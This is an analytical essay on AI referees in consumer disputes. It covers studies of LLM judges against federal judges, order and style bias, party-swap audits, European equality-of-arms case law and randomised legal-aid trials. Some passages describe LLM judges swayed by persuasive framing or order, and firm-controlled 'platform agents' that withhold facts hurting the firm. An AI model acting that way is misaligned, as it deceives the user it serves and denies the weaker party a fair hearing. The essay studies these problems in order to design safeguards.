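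The federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unpleasant, even though this shouldn't have mattered, and precedent had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran ran 25 times on each of the four versions, followed precedent rather than sympathy. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was likeable, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then told the model that real judges often consider sympathy, and in a separate prompt told it to reason as a legal realist (someone who holds that judges do and should look beyond the formal rules). It still didn't favour the likeable defendant.

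In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a more routine case, which 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A passenger has suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life in a car crash. Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Sympathy did not significantly affect any of the decision-makers this time, but they differed greatly in how often they followed the law. The table combines both experiments, each of which used a different group of federal judges.

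| Decision-maker | Did sympathy affect the war-crimes verdict? | Followed the law in the car-crash case |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Yes | 52% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | At one of two settings | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 50% |
| o4-mini | No | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At one of two settings, against the likeable defendant | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 100% |
| GPT-5 | No figure | 100% |

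So the strongest models newer than GPT-4o were stricter, but not all newer models were. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it saw only summaries of the longest documents. But by their own description, those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so there is probably another reason.

In the car-crash case, the judges tended to depart from the law by avoiding the cap. The cap was the correct result in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%, presumably because it seemed to them unfair to someone with such injuries. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the law required it. Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges who avoided the cap were wrong, since most judges in the study were working under a flexible standard that arguably let them avoid it.

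Strictness can hurt a weaker party. Suppose the firm's contract recognises a cancellation only if it is in writing. A human judge who believes the customer phoned might look for a way round that clause. A strict AI judge would enforce it, and the customer would lose even with a recording of the call. The firm's lawyers wrote the clause, so the judge would be enforcing an advantage that the firm secured before the dispute began.

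Posner and Saran see value in human flexibility, which lets judges avoid absurd or unpopular results. They also argue that if strictness made judges better, law students would judge better than professionals, which they find implausible. This argument isn't decisive, because experience could make judges better at most of their work but worse at ignoring a likeable defendant.

Flexibility can also favour the stronger party. The clerk in Galanter's account was being flexible when he was more receptive to the creditors he knew. A party with a better advocate will also usually be better at giving the judge a reason to depart from a rule. Strict application therefore seems the safer default for an AI referee, provided that it applies protective rules just as strictly. If the law voids unfair terms in consumer contracts, the judge should apply that rule to the writing clause.

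Strictness also helps only where the law gives a clear answer. The law gave no clear answer in the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, and advocacy could sway even strong models in those cases.

### Four countermeasures in the $4,000 dispute

The simplest countermeasure is to have a program replace the names and letterhead of the firm and its lawyers with neutral labels before the judge reads anything. The program has to keep the words "customer" and "provider", since consumer law may depend on those roles. The judge may still recognise a large company from its contract or billing records. The judge also needs some names, for example when the weight of an expert's report depends on who wrote it.

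Style is harder to remove. One could instruct the judge to ignore it, but Zhao and colleagues found a drawback when they tested pairs in which the plain answer was somewhat better and the worse answer had citations. Strong instructions to ignore citations stopped the judges from picking the worse answer, but also led them to declare ties where human annotators agreed that the plain answer was better. That would be a serious fault in a referee, who has to award the $4,000 to somebody and would normally decide a tie on the facts against the party with the burden of proof.

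Zhao and colleagues had more success with two separate steps. A model first restated both answers in the same form, without the citation display but with the reasoning and any gaps in it. A judge then compared the restated versions without seeing the originals. With this method, the judges' rate of picking the better answer was between 96.5% and 100%. In the $4,000 dispute, the restated file might look like this:

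| Issue | Customer | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer phone before the renewal date? | Yes. Support: own statement | No. Support: account log shows no call |
| Did the customer ask to cancel? | Yes. Support: own statement | No. Support: account log shows no request |
| Does a phone call count as cancellation? | Yes. Support: none given | No. Support: clause requiring written notice |

The eight pages and the three paragraphs now take up about the same space. The length limit should apply to each point, because a limit on the whole case would force the side with more good points to drop some of them. The restating model should also merge duplicates, so that a firm with twenty agents can't win by making the same point in twenty ways.

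This step needs a good model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model that summarised their trials with a much smaller one, the quality score fell from 5.47 to 5.00. The parties should also be able to correct mistakes, as they can under the AAA's procedure, but the firm's agent could use that chance to put the persuasive wording back in. A sensible limit would be to accept only corrections that identify an omission or an error.

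Next, the judge decides the case twice, in separate sessions, once with the customer's column first and once with the firm's. The verdict stands if it is the same both times, and otherwise a person reviews the case. The large Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models reversed their verdicts in 11% to 18% of the split appeals. At that rate, a person would have to review 110 to 180 of every thousand billing disputes, but the real number would probably be lower because most billing disputes are easier than a split appeal.

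That person should read both sets of reasons before deciding. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose between a piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. Some models chose correctly when the two versions were shown in one order but not in the other. Among the more capable models, the reasons given for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time (92% for Claude Opus 4.6). So when two verdicts conflict, one may be based on a real point missed in the other reading. Order often affected the models' reported confidence even when they were right both times, so high confidence in the first verdict is a poor reason to skip the second.

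Judging in both orders won't catch a judge that favors the better-written brief in either order, or one that is biased towards one kind of party. To check for that second bias, the operator can run a party-swap audit, which exchanges the parties' identities and keeps the facts and evidence the same. In the swapped version of this dispute, a self-employed consultant has charged a large company $4,000 for another year of a service, and the company says it cancelled by phone. If the provider won in the original and loses now, the judge may be responding to who the parties are. The result could also change legitimately if consumer law applies to only one version, so the auditor should use cases in which the same law applies to both.

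Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, used a similar design on a large scale. Twenty models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with the facts fixed and the defendant's background varied, and produced 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was opposed to their own. Wu had given each juror a biography and a political leaning, so the result doesn't measure the bias of a model that has instructions to be neutral. It does show that such an audit is practical for hundreds of cases at a time. (Wu also found that in 15 of the 20 models the defendant's own statement made the average verdict harsher. A customer whose agent recommends an emotional plea may be getting bad advice.)

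A single changed verdict proves little, because models sometimes change their answer when nothing in the file has changed. The auditor therefore needs to rerun the original files for comparison and check which party the changes favour. Suppose swapping identities changes 28 verdicts out of 200. If 14 move towards the large company and 14 away from it, the judge is inconsistent but not biased. If 22 move towards the company and 6 away, the operator should stop using that judge until someone has found the cause.

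The customer can still lose even if all four countermeasures work perfectly. The restated file has no row for the recording of the call, because the customer doesn't know that one might exist and the firm hasn't mentioned it. The recording will stay on the firm's servers unless the referee asks for it. Without it, the judge has only the customer's unsupported statement that the call took place to weigh against an account log, and it will probably believe the log whatever order the two appear in and whatever names the parties are given.

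## The legal test of equality of arms

In the $4,000 dispute, a referee that reads only what the parties submit applies the same rule to both, but only the firm can present the best evidence about the phone call. Courts have dealt with problems like this for decades, and one of the most developed answers comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair hearing in disputes about their civil rights and obligations, and the court treats equality of arms as part of a fair hearing.

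### Two men at a meeting

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a Dutch company, said that its bank had agreed orally in December 1980 to raise its credit limit by 1.6 million guilders. The bank denied this. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had attended the decisive meeting. Dombo sued the bank and, as the plaintiff, had to prove the agreement.

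Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case. For a company, the ban covered its legal representatives. Dombo's director therefore couldn't testify, but the bank's branch manager could, because he was only an employee. Dombo dismissed its director, who registered as unemployed, but the Dutch judge decided that the dismissal was a sham to let him testify. The branch manager testified, and Dombo lost.

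The Strasbourg court held, by five votes to four, that Dombo had not had a fair hearing, even though the ban on testifying was the same for both sides. The two men had negotiated on an equal footing, so the court found it difficult to see why only one of them should give evidence. Its test was that each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that don't place it at a substantial disadvantage against its opponent.

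"Reasonable opportunity" concerns what a party can actually do, such as call a witness or answer a document. "Substantial disadvantage" is a comparison between the two sides, and the word "substantial" allows small differences. The *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, lists cases in which the court found a breach and cases in which it did not.

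| Case | Difference between the parties | Did it breach equality of arms? |
|---|---|---|
| Platakou v. Greece (2001) | Time stopped running against one party only | Yes |
| Yvon v. France (2003) | One party had much better access to relevant information, a dominant position and considerable influence on the court's assessment | Yes |
| Vardanyan and Nanushyan v. Armenia (2016) | The judge refused to postpone a hearing although one party was in hospital and his lawyer couldn't attend | Yes |
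| Ankerl v. Switzerland (1996) | One side's witness gave evidence under oath and the other's did not | No, because it hadn't influenced the outcome |
| Ali Riza v. Switzerland (2021) | One party had more time to prepare its reply | No, because the case was fairly simple and the other party had already had many chances to state his case |

Dombo also wanted compensation, on the assumption that it would have won if its director had testified. The court refused to assume this, because his testimony might only have produced two opposing statements, leaving a Dutch court to choose between them on other evidence. Dombo's right to present its witness therefore did not include a right to a better chance of winning. The court found a breach without deciding whether the testimony would have changed the result, while in Ankerl the lack of any effect on the result counted against a breach. The two cases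 are compatible if a breach requires a disadvantage that could have affected the decision, but not proof that it did.

Four judges dissented. One, Judge Martens, worried that people might read "substantial disadvantage" as a duty to change the rules of evidence until both sides had equal chances of success. He thought equality of arms in civil cases could only be formal, meaning that both sides have an equal opportunity to present their arguments and evidence. He assumed that the majority agreed and had chosen its words badly.

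Martens was right to reject equal chances as a goal. But a purely formal test would have missed what went wrong for Dombo, because the rule that barred its director from testifying applied in the same form to the bank. He argued more persuasively that the Dutch court had ruled against Dombo mainly because nobody had put such a large credit agreement in writing, so the director's testimony might not have helped much.

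### When permission is not enough

Dombo needed only permission to call its witness, but some parties can't present their case even with every permission they need. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Airey v. Ireland* (1979) concerned Johanna Airey, who wanted a judicial separation from her husband. Ireland did not allow divorce, and only the High Court could grant a separation. If her husband contested the case, a lawyer would have cost her between £800 and £1,200, or 20 to 30 weeks of her pay at the end of 1978. Ireland had no legal aid for civil cases, and she couldn't find a lawyer who would act for her.

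The Irish government replied that Airey was free to appear without a lawyer, and that her personal circumstances stood in her way, not anything the state had done. The court rejected both arguments. The Convention guarantees rights that are "practical and effective", and a state must sometimes act to make them so. Airey would have had to follow a complex procedure and prove cruelty, perhaps with witnesses and experts, in a dispute that was bound to upset her. The court didn't think she could do this effectively, even with the help that judges gave to people without lawyers. It also noted that the petitioner had a lawyer in all 255 of Ireland's separation cases from 1972 to 1978.

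The court acknowledged that some people can manage without a lawyer, even in a high court. It also let Ireland choose the remedy, which could be legal aid or a simpler procedure. The Council of Europe's *Airey v. Ireland* reports that Ireland introduced legal aid for a range of civil matters in 1980.

Later cases turned this reasoning into three main factors: what is at stake for the party, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the party can represent itself. Two English libel cases show how much these factors can vary. In both, a richer opponent sued people who had to prove that what they had published was true, without legal aid, which the state did not offer for libel. In McVicar v. the United Kingdom (2002), reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, a famous athlete had sued a journalist over an article about doping. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Steel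 and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), McDonald's had sued two campaigners over a leaflet.

| Factor | McVicar | Steel and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | His reputation and the athlete's legal costs; the athlete sought no damages | A claim for up to £100,000, and their freedom of expression |
| Complexity | One main allegation; a trial of just over two weeks | 313 court days, about 40,000 pages of documents and 130 witnesses in court |
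| Capacity | An educated, experienced journalist with a specialist lawyer for the seven weeks before the trial | Articulate and resourceful, but alone for most of the case, with occasional help from volunteer lawyers |
| Was the hearing unfair? | No | Yes |

The trial in the McDonald's case was the longest in English legal history. Helen Steel worked part-time in a bar for about £65 a week, when she had work. David Morris was an unemployed single father. They raised about £40,000 in donations, while McDonald's spent an estimated £10 million or more, about 250 times as much. Transcripts of the trial cost £750 a day. McDonald's at first gave Steel and Morris free copies, but stopped when they refused to promise to use them only for the trial. After that they could afford only cheaper copies that arrived three weeks late, so they often had to question witnesses without a proper record of what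 earlier witnesses had said.

Steel and Morris also made mistakes that a lawyer would probably have avoided, such as withdrawing six of their seven grounds from one appeal because they wrongly believed they could raise them again later. They proved several of the leaflet's claims, but Steel still ended up owing £36,000, more than ten years of her pay, and Morris £40,000, although McDonald's never tried to collect.

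The British government pointed out that the judges had been very accommodating. The trial judge had reworded the pair's questions to witnesses and had not insisted on the usual formalities, and the appeal judges had done their own legal research. The Strasbourg court accepted that the judges had done their best, but held that in a case this complex their help was no substitute for "competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer". This matters for an AI referee because patience and clear explanations are the help that a language model can most easily give. Such help may be enough in a two-week case about one allegation, but it would not have been enough for Steel and Morris.

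The pair had made an earlier complaint, which failed in 1993 partly because they seemed to be defending themselves tenaciously. The trial had not yet begun, and nobody could have foreseen how large the case would become. A referee that checks the balance between the parties only at the start can also misjudge it.

### What follows for private arbitration

These duties bind states. They don't directly bind a company, an arbitration provider or the developer of an AI referee, and they don't apply at all in the United States, where the AAA is based. The runner Caster Semenya challenged the eligibility rules of World Athletics, which governs her sport. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Switzerland, ruled against her, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the award. As the UK Human Rights Blog (2025) explains, she then had to bring her case against Switzerland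 rather than World Athletics.

In Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland (2018, also on lagen.nu), the court had explained why a state can be responsible for what a private tribunal does. Swiss law let the Federal Supreme Court review CAS awards for certain defects. When that court dismissed the two athletes' appeals, it gave the awards legal force, so Switzerland could be responsible for what the tribunal had done. By the same logic, a European customer with a complaint about an AI arbitrator would first have to challenge the award in a national court, and could bring a case against the state if that court upheld it.

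A party can also give up some of these protections by agreeing to arbitration. The waiver must be "free, lawful and unequivocal" (the judgment, as translated by Strasbourg Observers, 2018). According to the court's guide, nobody can waive a right without knowing that it exists. If arbitration is compulsory, the tribunal must provide all the Article 6 guarantees (Wolters Kluwer, *How the European Court for Human Rights Interferes in (Sports) Arbitration*).

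Arbitration can be compulsory even if no law requires it. The European Court of Human Rights treated speed skater Claudia Pechstein's arbitration as compulsory because she had to accept the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) or risk exclusion from international competition. Footballer Adrian Mutu could have chosen otherwise under his sport's rules, but he kept his right to an independent tribunal because he had challenged one of the arbitrators and so had not clearly waived that right. The court found the CAS independent enough in both cases, and the only breach it found was the refusal to give Pechstein a public hearing, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The procedures followed by the Court of Arbitration for Sport complied with* (2018).

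A customer who clicks "accept" on a contract with an arbitration clause is somewhere between the two athletes in Mutu and Pechstein. The customer can usually find another provider, whereas Pechstein had no other international skating circuit. But if every provider has the same clause, customers have little choice. Few of them know what they are waiving, either. The judgment doesn't settle how the court would treat them. An agreement to use an AI referee for a dispute that has already arisen is easier to defend as voluntary, if the customer can refuse and go to a court or a human arbitrator.

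Semenya's case shows that unequal power can also affect how closely a national court must check an arbitration award. In 2025 the Strasbourg court held that the Swiss court should have examined the award in her case with particular rigour. Homburger's *ECtHR in Semenya v. Switzerland* gives three reasons: the arbitration was compulsory, athletes and governing bodies are structurally unequal, and the dispute concerned fundamental rights. The stricter standard could extend to other kinds of mandatory arbitration, according to *The ECtHR’s Final Ruling in Semenya v Switzerland*. A dispute over a $4,000 bill for a service probably wouldn't qualify, since it involves no fundamental right of that sort.

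Arbitrators also have a duty that doesn't depend on the Convention. Many countries have adopted the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). Article 18 requires that the parties be "treated with equality" and that each have "a full opportunity of presenting his case". The parties can't contract out of these requirements, and a court can set aside an award if a party was unable to present its case. Some countries, including Germany, also apply the same rule to domestic arbitration.

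"Full opportunity" doesn't mean unlimited time or paperwork. When UNCITRAL revised its separate arbitration rules in 2010, it replaced "full" with "reasonable". The two halves of Article 18, equal treatment and a full opportunity to present one's case, can also conflict. If an arbitrator helps only the customer, the firm may complain of unequal treatment, but without help the customer may be unable to present a case. The arbitrator can often avoid this by offering the same step to both sides, even if only one needs it. The Dutch judge could have done this in Dombo's case by hearing both men.

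### A procedure for an AI referee

Neither the Convention nor Article 18 tells a referee how to measure a disadvantage. An AI referee could turn the cases into a procedure like this:

1. **Inputs.** For each disputed point, the referee records what each party has submitted, what other evidence probably exists and who holds it. It also notes the stakes relative to each party's means, the complexity of the case, and each party's capacity, including any help it has and any deadlines or arguments it has missed.
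2. **Threshold.** The referee looks for relevant evidence or arguments that one party can present and the other can't. It then decides the case again on the assumption that the missing item favours the party who lacks it. If the result changes, the disadvantage is substantial.
3. **Missed chances.** The referee checks whether the party knew about the opportunity and could have used it. In McVicar, the English courts excluded two witnesses' evidence because the journalist had broken clear rules about written statements, and the Strasbourg court saw nothing unfair in that. Someone who has never heard of a procedure hasn't declined to use it.
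4. **Remedy.** The referee chooses the smallest step that gives the party a real opportunity, and offers it to both sides if possible. It might ask a question, allow more time, simplify a form or order a party to produce a document. If the case is too complex for these to work, the party needs someone to represent it.
5. **Second check.** Both sides comment on anything new, and the referee repeats the test before it decides.

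The threshold step suits an AI referee because an AI can easily decide a case twice. The assumption has to be plausible, because every case would cross the threshold if the referee could assume the firm's files held a signed confession.

In the $4,000 dispute, the stakes are moderate for the customer, since the sum is five weeks' pay for someone who takes home $800 a week. It is almost nothing to the firm. The case is simple, with three questions and a few pages of evidence. The customer can write a clear statement and has a free AI assistant. On these facts the customer is closer to McVicar than to Steel and Morris, so the test probably wouldn't entitle them to an advocate.

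Firms often record support calls, so a recording could plausibly confirm the customer's claim that they cancelled in one. The customer could in theory ask for it. The referee's operator can check how useful that right is in practice by counting how often past customers used it, much as the Strasbourg court used the 255 separation cases. If only six of the last thousand customers asked for a recording (an invented figure), most probably didn't know they could.

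The next step is to decide the case again as if the recording showed a clear cancellation. The firm's contract recognises only written notice. If that clause is valid, the customer loses whatever they said on the phone, and the missing recording is not a substantial disadvantage. If the clause is void, the recording could decide the case. The referee therefore has to consider the clause before it can apply the test, although the customer hasn't challenged it. (EU law requires courts to review consumer contract terms for unfairness.)

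If the clause is void, the referee orders both sides to produce any record of calls between them in the month before the renewal. The firm has to look for the recording, and the customer may find the call on a phone bill. The order doesn't favour the customer's version, because the recording may show that the customer only asked about the price.

This kind of help is better for accuracy than a general lean towards customers. In the earlier example of a thousand disputes, such a lean raised the tilted referee's mistakes from 155 to 165. If recordings instead raise the success rate of customers who are right from 60% to 80%, and leave the rate for those who are wrong at 5%, mistakes fall to 95. The 5% may also fall, since recordings will expose customers who never cancelled.

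### Advantages above the threshold

Once the firm has produced the recording, the customer may well have a reasonable opportunity to present their case, even though the firm still has the better agent, the twenty drafts and the experience of a thousand disputes. Likewise, the court might have considered the trial of Steel and Morris fair if they had had one good libel lawyer, even though McDonald's would still have had a whole team and far more money.

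Such advantages can change results. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the strongest AI advocate usually beat the weakest, even though every advocate could present its full case.

The Strasbourg court held in Steel and Morris that a state need not use public money to achieve total equality between the parties. A state may restrict the right of access to a court if the restriction is proportionate and has a legitimate aim. Legal aid can therefore depend on a person's finances or prospects of success. In Airey the court noted that the Convention promises free legal help only in criminal cases, so a duty to provide it in every civil dispute would go too far. It also recognised that progress on social and economic rights depends largely on what a state can afford.

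The court also refused to hold that a large multinational should lose the right to sue for libel, or that the campaigners should have been excused from proving their claims. Companies have reputations to defend, and shareholders and employees depend on them. But if a state lets a company sue, it must make sure the defendants can answer the claim.

The argument from cost is much weaker for an AI referee. A lawyer for a 313-day trial is expensive, but an extra AI agent for a billing dispute may cost a few dollars. Making help depend on a party's prospects would also be awkward, because the referee would have to judge the case before hearing it properly. If an operator wants to ration help this way, a separate system should decide who gets it.

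A better reason not to make total equality a duty is that the firm can respond to any help for the customer by spending more, so a referee that tried to keep the sides level would have to keep measuring both and adding help. Parties would also gain by seeming less capable than they are. It is much easier to check whether a party had a chance to present a particular document or witness. The threshold therefore works well as a minimum for every AI referee, but a referee has little reason to stop there when more help costs almost nothing.

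## Giving the weaker party help to present its case

The referee could help the customer in the $4,000 dispute by explaining the procedure, asking questions and forgiving small mistakes. Or somebody could give the customer a separate advocate, which would have to be an AI agent in a dispute this small. Judges have long helped people without lawyers, and researchers have used randomised trials to measure what a lawyer adds.

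### What judges may do for people without lawyers

The highest courts of Canada, England and the United States have all ruled on cases of this sort. In the Canadian case, Valentin Pintea was suing in Alberta without a lawyer and missed some case management meetings. The judge held him in contempt, threw out his claim and ordered him to pay $83,000 in costs, according to the National Self-Represented Litigants Project's *Pintea v. Johns, 2017 SCC 23* (2017). The Supreme Court of Canada restored the claim and cancelled the costs in *Pintea v. Johns* (2017), because the judge had never considered whether Pintea knew about two of the three orders to attend.

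One of the judgment's five short paragraphs endorses a Statement of Principles that the Canadian Judicial Council adopted in 2006. Under that statement, a judge may explain the process, check that both parties understand it, give information about the law and the evidence it requires, change the order in which evidence comes in, and question witnesses. Judges should also make sure that procedural rules don't "unjustly hinder" people without lawyers, and should not refuse them relief over a minor defect, according to passages that the National Self-Represented Litigants Project (2021) quotes from a later case. But Pintea won on ordinary contempt law, so his case doesn't show how far a judge may go when helping one party disadvantages the other.

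That question decided the UK Supreme Court's *Barton v Wright Hassall LLP* (2018). Mark Barton, who had no lawyer, was suing his former law firm. He emailed the claim form to the firm's solicitors on the last day it was valid. They replied ten days later that they had never agreed to accept service by email, and by then it was too late to sue. Barton asked the court to treat the email as valid service, and lost by three votes to two.

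Lord Sumption, for the majority, accepted that many people have no choice but to represent themselves. Judges may make allowances for them in managing cases and conducting hearings, but will not usually hold them to a lower standard of compliance with the rules. Family Law's *Supreme Court* (2018) quotes him as saying that any advantage for the unrepresented party "imposes a corresponding disadvantage on the other side". Excusing Barton's mistake would have deprived Wright Hassall of a complete defence. The two dissenters thought this defence was a windfall, since the solicitors had learned from the email everything they would have learned from proper service. They also pointed out that an authoritative handbook for people without lawyers contained the same mistake.

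The Law Gazette reported that the solicitors had no duty to point out Barton's mistake. An AI referee that received the documents could have pointed it out within seconds, while he still had a few hours to serve the form properly. Wright Hassall would have lost only the benefit of his mistake. It seems much better to warn people before a deadline than to argue afterwards about whether to excuse their mistakes.

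The US Supreme Court's *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) concerned a father, Turner, who owed $5,728.76 in child support. A court may not jail someone for civil contempt if he is unable to pay. At a brief hearing where neither parent had a lawyer, the judge asked Turner whether he had anything to say, and Turner apologised and talked about his drug use and his broken back. The judge never asked whether he could pay, left that part of the contempt form blank and sentenced him to twelve months in jail.

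The Supreme Court held that Turner had no automatic right to a free lawyer, even with a year in jail at stake, but that his hearing was unfair because he had received neither a lawyer nor equivalent safeguards. Four cheaper safeguards could have been enough: notice that his ability to pay was the critical issue, a form asking about his finances, a chance to respond, and an express finding that he could pay.

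The court refused a general right to a lawyer partly because the mother didn't have one either. Giving only the father a lawyer could delay the proceedings and make them less fair overall, and a family might wrongly lose its support as a result. The court left open what should happen when the opponent is the state, which usually has a lawyer, or when a case is unusually complex. An AI referee could follow the same reasoning. If two neighbours without agents are arguing over a fence, it should offer an agent to both or to neither. But the firm in the $4,000 dispute already has an agent, so giving the customer one makes the dispute less lopsided.

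Turner's four safeguards also suit an AI referee. In the $4,000 dispute, the referee would tell both parties that the case depends on whether the customer cancelled before the renewal date and whether a phone call was enough to cancel. Each party would fill in a short form with the date of the call, the number the customer used and any record of the call. Each could then respond to the other's form, and the referee would include a finding on each issue in its decision.

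### Can a coach also be the judge?

Suppose the referee privately advises the customer to challenge the contract's clause on written notice. The referee then has to rule on its own argument, which it will probably be inclined to favor. The customer might also admit to the referee that they can't remember whether they asked to cancel or only asked about the price. People tell an adviser things like this in confidence, and the adviser needs to know them to give good advice. If the firm learns that the referee has been helping to write the customer's case, it has good reason to distrust the ruling.

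Explaining the procedure to both sides helps only the customer in practice, because the firm already knows which questions are decisive and what evidence counts. The usual reply is that the explanation favours neither side, and it does give the customer nothing that the firm lacks. Lord Sumption's point about a corresponding disadvantage has much less force here than it had against Barton, because telling a customer that a phone bill is worth attaching makes the firm worse off only if the bill supports the customer's story.

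This reply works for explanations and for open questions. It doesn't work for drafting arguments, and there are some awkward cases in between.

| What the referee might do | Can it stay neutral? |
|---|---|
| Tell both sides which questions will decide the case | Yes |
| Ask both sides for any record of the call | Yes |
| Point out that the customer's statement has no date, and allow two days to add one | Yes, if it does the same for gaps in the firm's statement |
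| Advise the customer to argue that the clause is unfair | Doubtful; it should put the question to both sides openly |
| Write the customer's reply | No; this is an advocate's job |

An operator can run the referee and a helper as separate AI systems with no shared memory, a separation that a single human judge can't make. The customer can then admit weaknesses to the helper without the referee finding out. But if both run on the same model, the helper may produce the kind of argument that the referee finds persuasive. The operator should therefore use different models and test for this problem, which in effect makes the helper a separate advocate.

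### What an advocate adds

Comparing people who have lawyers with people who don't is a poor way to measure what lawyers achieve, because lawyers tend to choose the better cases. A few researchers have avoided this problem by choosing at random who is offered a lawyer.

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (Seron and colleagues, 2001) studied 268 tenants in Manhattan, half of them randomly selected for help from a legal-aid programme. Almost all landlords in that court had lawyers and very few tenants did. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied 207 people in disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. Law students from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau offered to represent 78 of them, chosen at random.

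Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, tested whether full representation works better than limited help. In 129 eviction cases in a Massachusetts district court, all the tenants could get instruction and help with their court forms, and a random subset were also offered a lawyer for the whole case. The researchers ran a similar trial in a specialised housing court, where the comparison group could get a lawyer's help for the day.

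| Trial | Outcome | With the fuller help | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York housing court | Final judgment against the tenant | 22% | 51% |
| Unemployment benefits | Claimant won | 76% | 72% |
| Massachusetts district court | Tenant kept the home | About two thirds | Just over one third |
| Massachusetts housing court | Tenant kept the home | No significant difference | No significant difference |

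The New York result is strong evidence that capability can change outcomes when the merits stay the same. Random selection should have given the two groups equally good cases on average, so unless the law gave judges a lot of discretion, at least one group was getting results that didn't follow the merits. The trial can't show which group, because the lawyers may have won cases for tenants with good defences who would otherwise have lost, for tenants with bad defences, or both.

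In the benefits trial, the difference of four percentage points could easily have been due to chance, and the offer of a lawyer delayed the decision by about two weeks, which matters to someone waiting for benefits. But with groups of only 78 and 129, the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 16. Some people in the comparison group also found representation elsewhere, so the measured effect of the offer would understate the effect of having a lawyer.

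The results may differ so much for several reasons. The officials who hear benefits cases in Massachusetts themselves question the parties, so they do part of a lawyer's job for everyone. Claimants there were also winning 72% of the time without the offer, which left less room for improvement. In the district court, the legal-aid lawyers looked for tenants whose cases a lawyer could change, and they litigated more aggressively than their counterparts in the housing court. The help given to the comparison group also matters a lot, since a lawyer for a day is closer to full representation than a lesson on filling in forms.

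These were human lawyers and law students, so the size of the effects may not carry over to AI agents. The pattern is still useful for designing an AI referee. An advocate probably adds least where the referee already asks the right questions, so a good referee and a good advocate can partly substitute for each other. But the district court trial gives reason not to rely on limited help alone. A free assistant that helps the customer fill in a form may be closer to the instruction given in that trial than to the help its lawyers gave.

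### Baseline agents

Several writers want everyone to have a reasonably good agent. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, compares this to providing public defenders for people who can't pay for a lawyer. Governments or charities would fund a basic agent for people on low incomes, perhaps through vouchers that let them choose a provider. Krier would give generous credits for things like democratic decisions and healthcare choices, and none for negotiating over garage parking or lawn ornaments. A disputed $4,000 bill is somewhere in between. Krier also suggests giving everybody a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like, so that no official has to decide which uses deserve credits.

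Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero as agents become a commodity, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is limited because agents in a dispute, unlike phones, compete directly with each other. In Project Deal, the users with the better model got better prices. A baseline agent that is excellent by last year's standards may therefore still lose to the firm's agent.

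The quality of the baseline matters, but Sharp and colleagues leave open how high it should be. They describe a proposal called universal basic agency, which holds that justice requires every citizen to have access to an agent. Each person's agent would have to be effective, but others could have better or more numerous ones. That is close to the European Court of Human Rights' approach to equality of arms. Sharp and colleagues also warn that if a government guarantees access through a single provider, it may lock people in and weaken competition. Vouchers would reduce that risk, although somebody would have to check that the cheap agents on offer work well.

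The American Arbitration Association's *Should AI Be Unleashed or Restrained in Arbitration?* reports that at its 2025 New York conference, Sarah Chojecki of ArbTech asked what happens when only one party has the technology. The article recommends that institutions develop transparency measures, disclosure protocols and safeguards. Disclosure alone wouldn't help the customer much, because the customer would still have one agent to the firm's twenty.

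### Whose agent is it?

A firm might build a free AI assistant into its app to help customers with disputes. The assistant could be very capable and still fail to mention that the firm might have a recording of the customer's call.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) use "platform agent" for an agent that a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests. They want "agent advocates" instead, which represent only the user, much as a lawyer should represent a client. An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It would preferably use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, because a company that rents out a closed model can change its strategy later. Most people would not make their own agent advocates, so Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to build them,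 with public funding for models and computing power.

An agent advocate would carry a credential, a certificate stating details such as which model it uses, what it can do, and which person or company is accountable for it. It could also certify that the agent has a duty of loyalty to its user. Kapoor and colleagues admit that making an agent reliably loyal is an unsolved problem, and that companies that start out building loyal agents will face the same temptations as the platforms. An operator that assigns agents to customers has a similar conflict of interest if the firm pays the operator. It could reduce the conflict by letting customers choose from several agents and testing each one on old cases. If an agent often fails to ask for records that would hurt the firm, the operator should stop using it.

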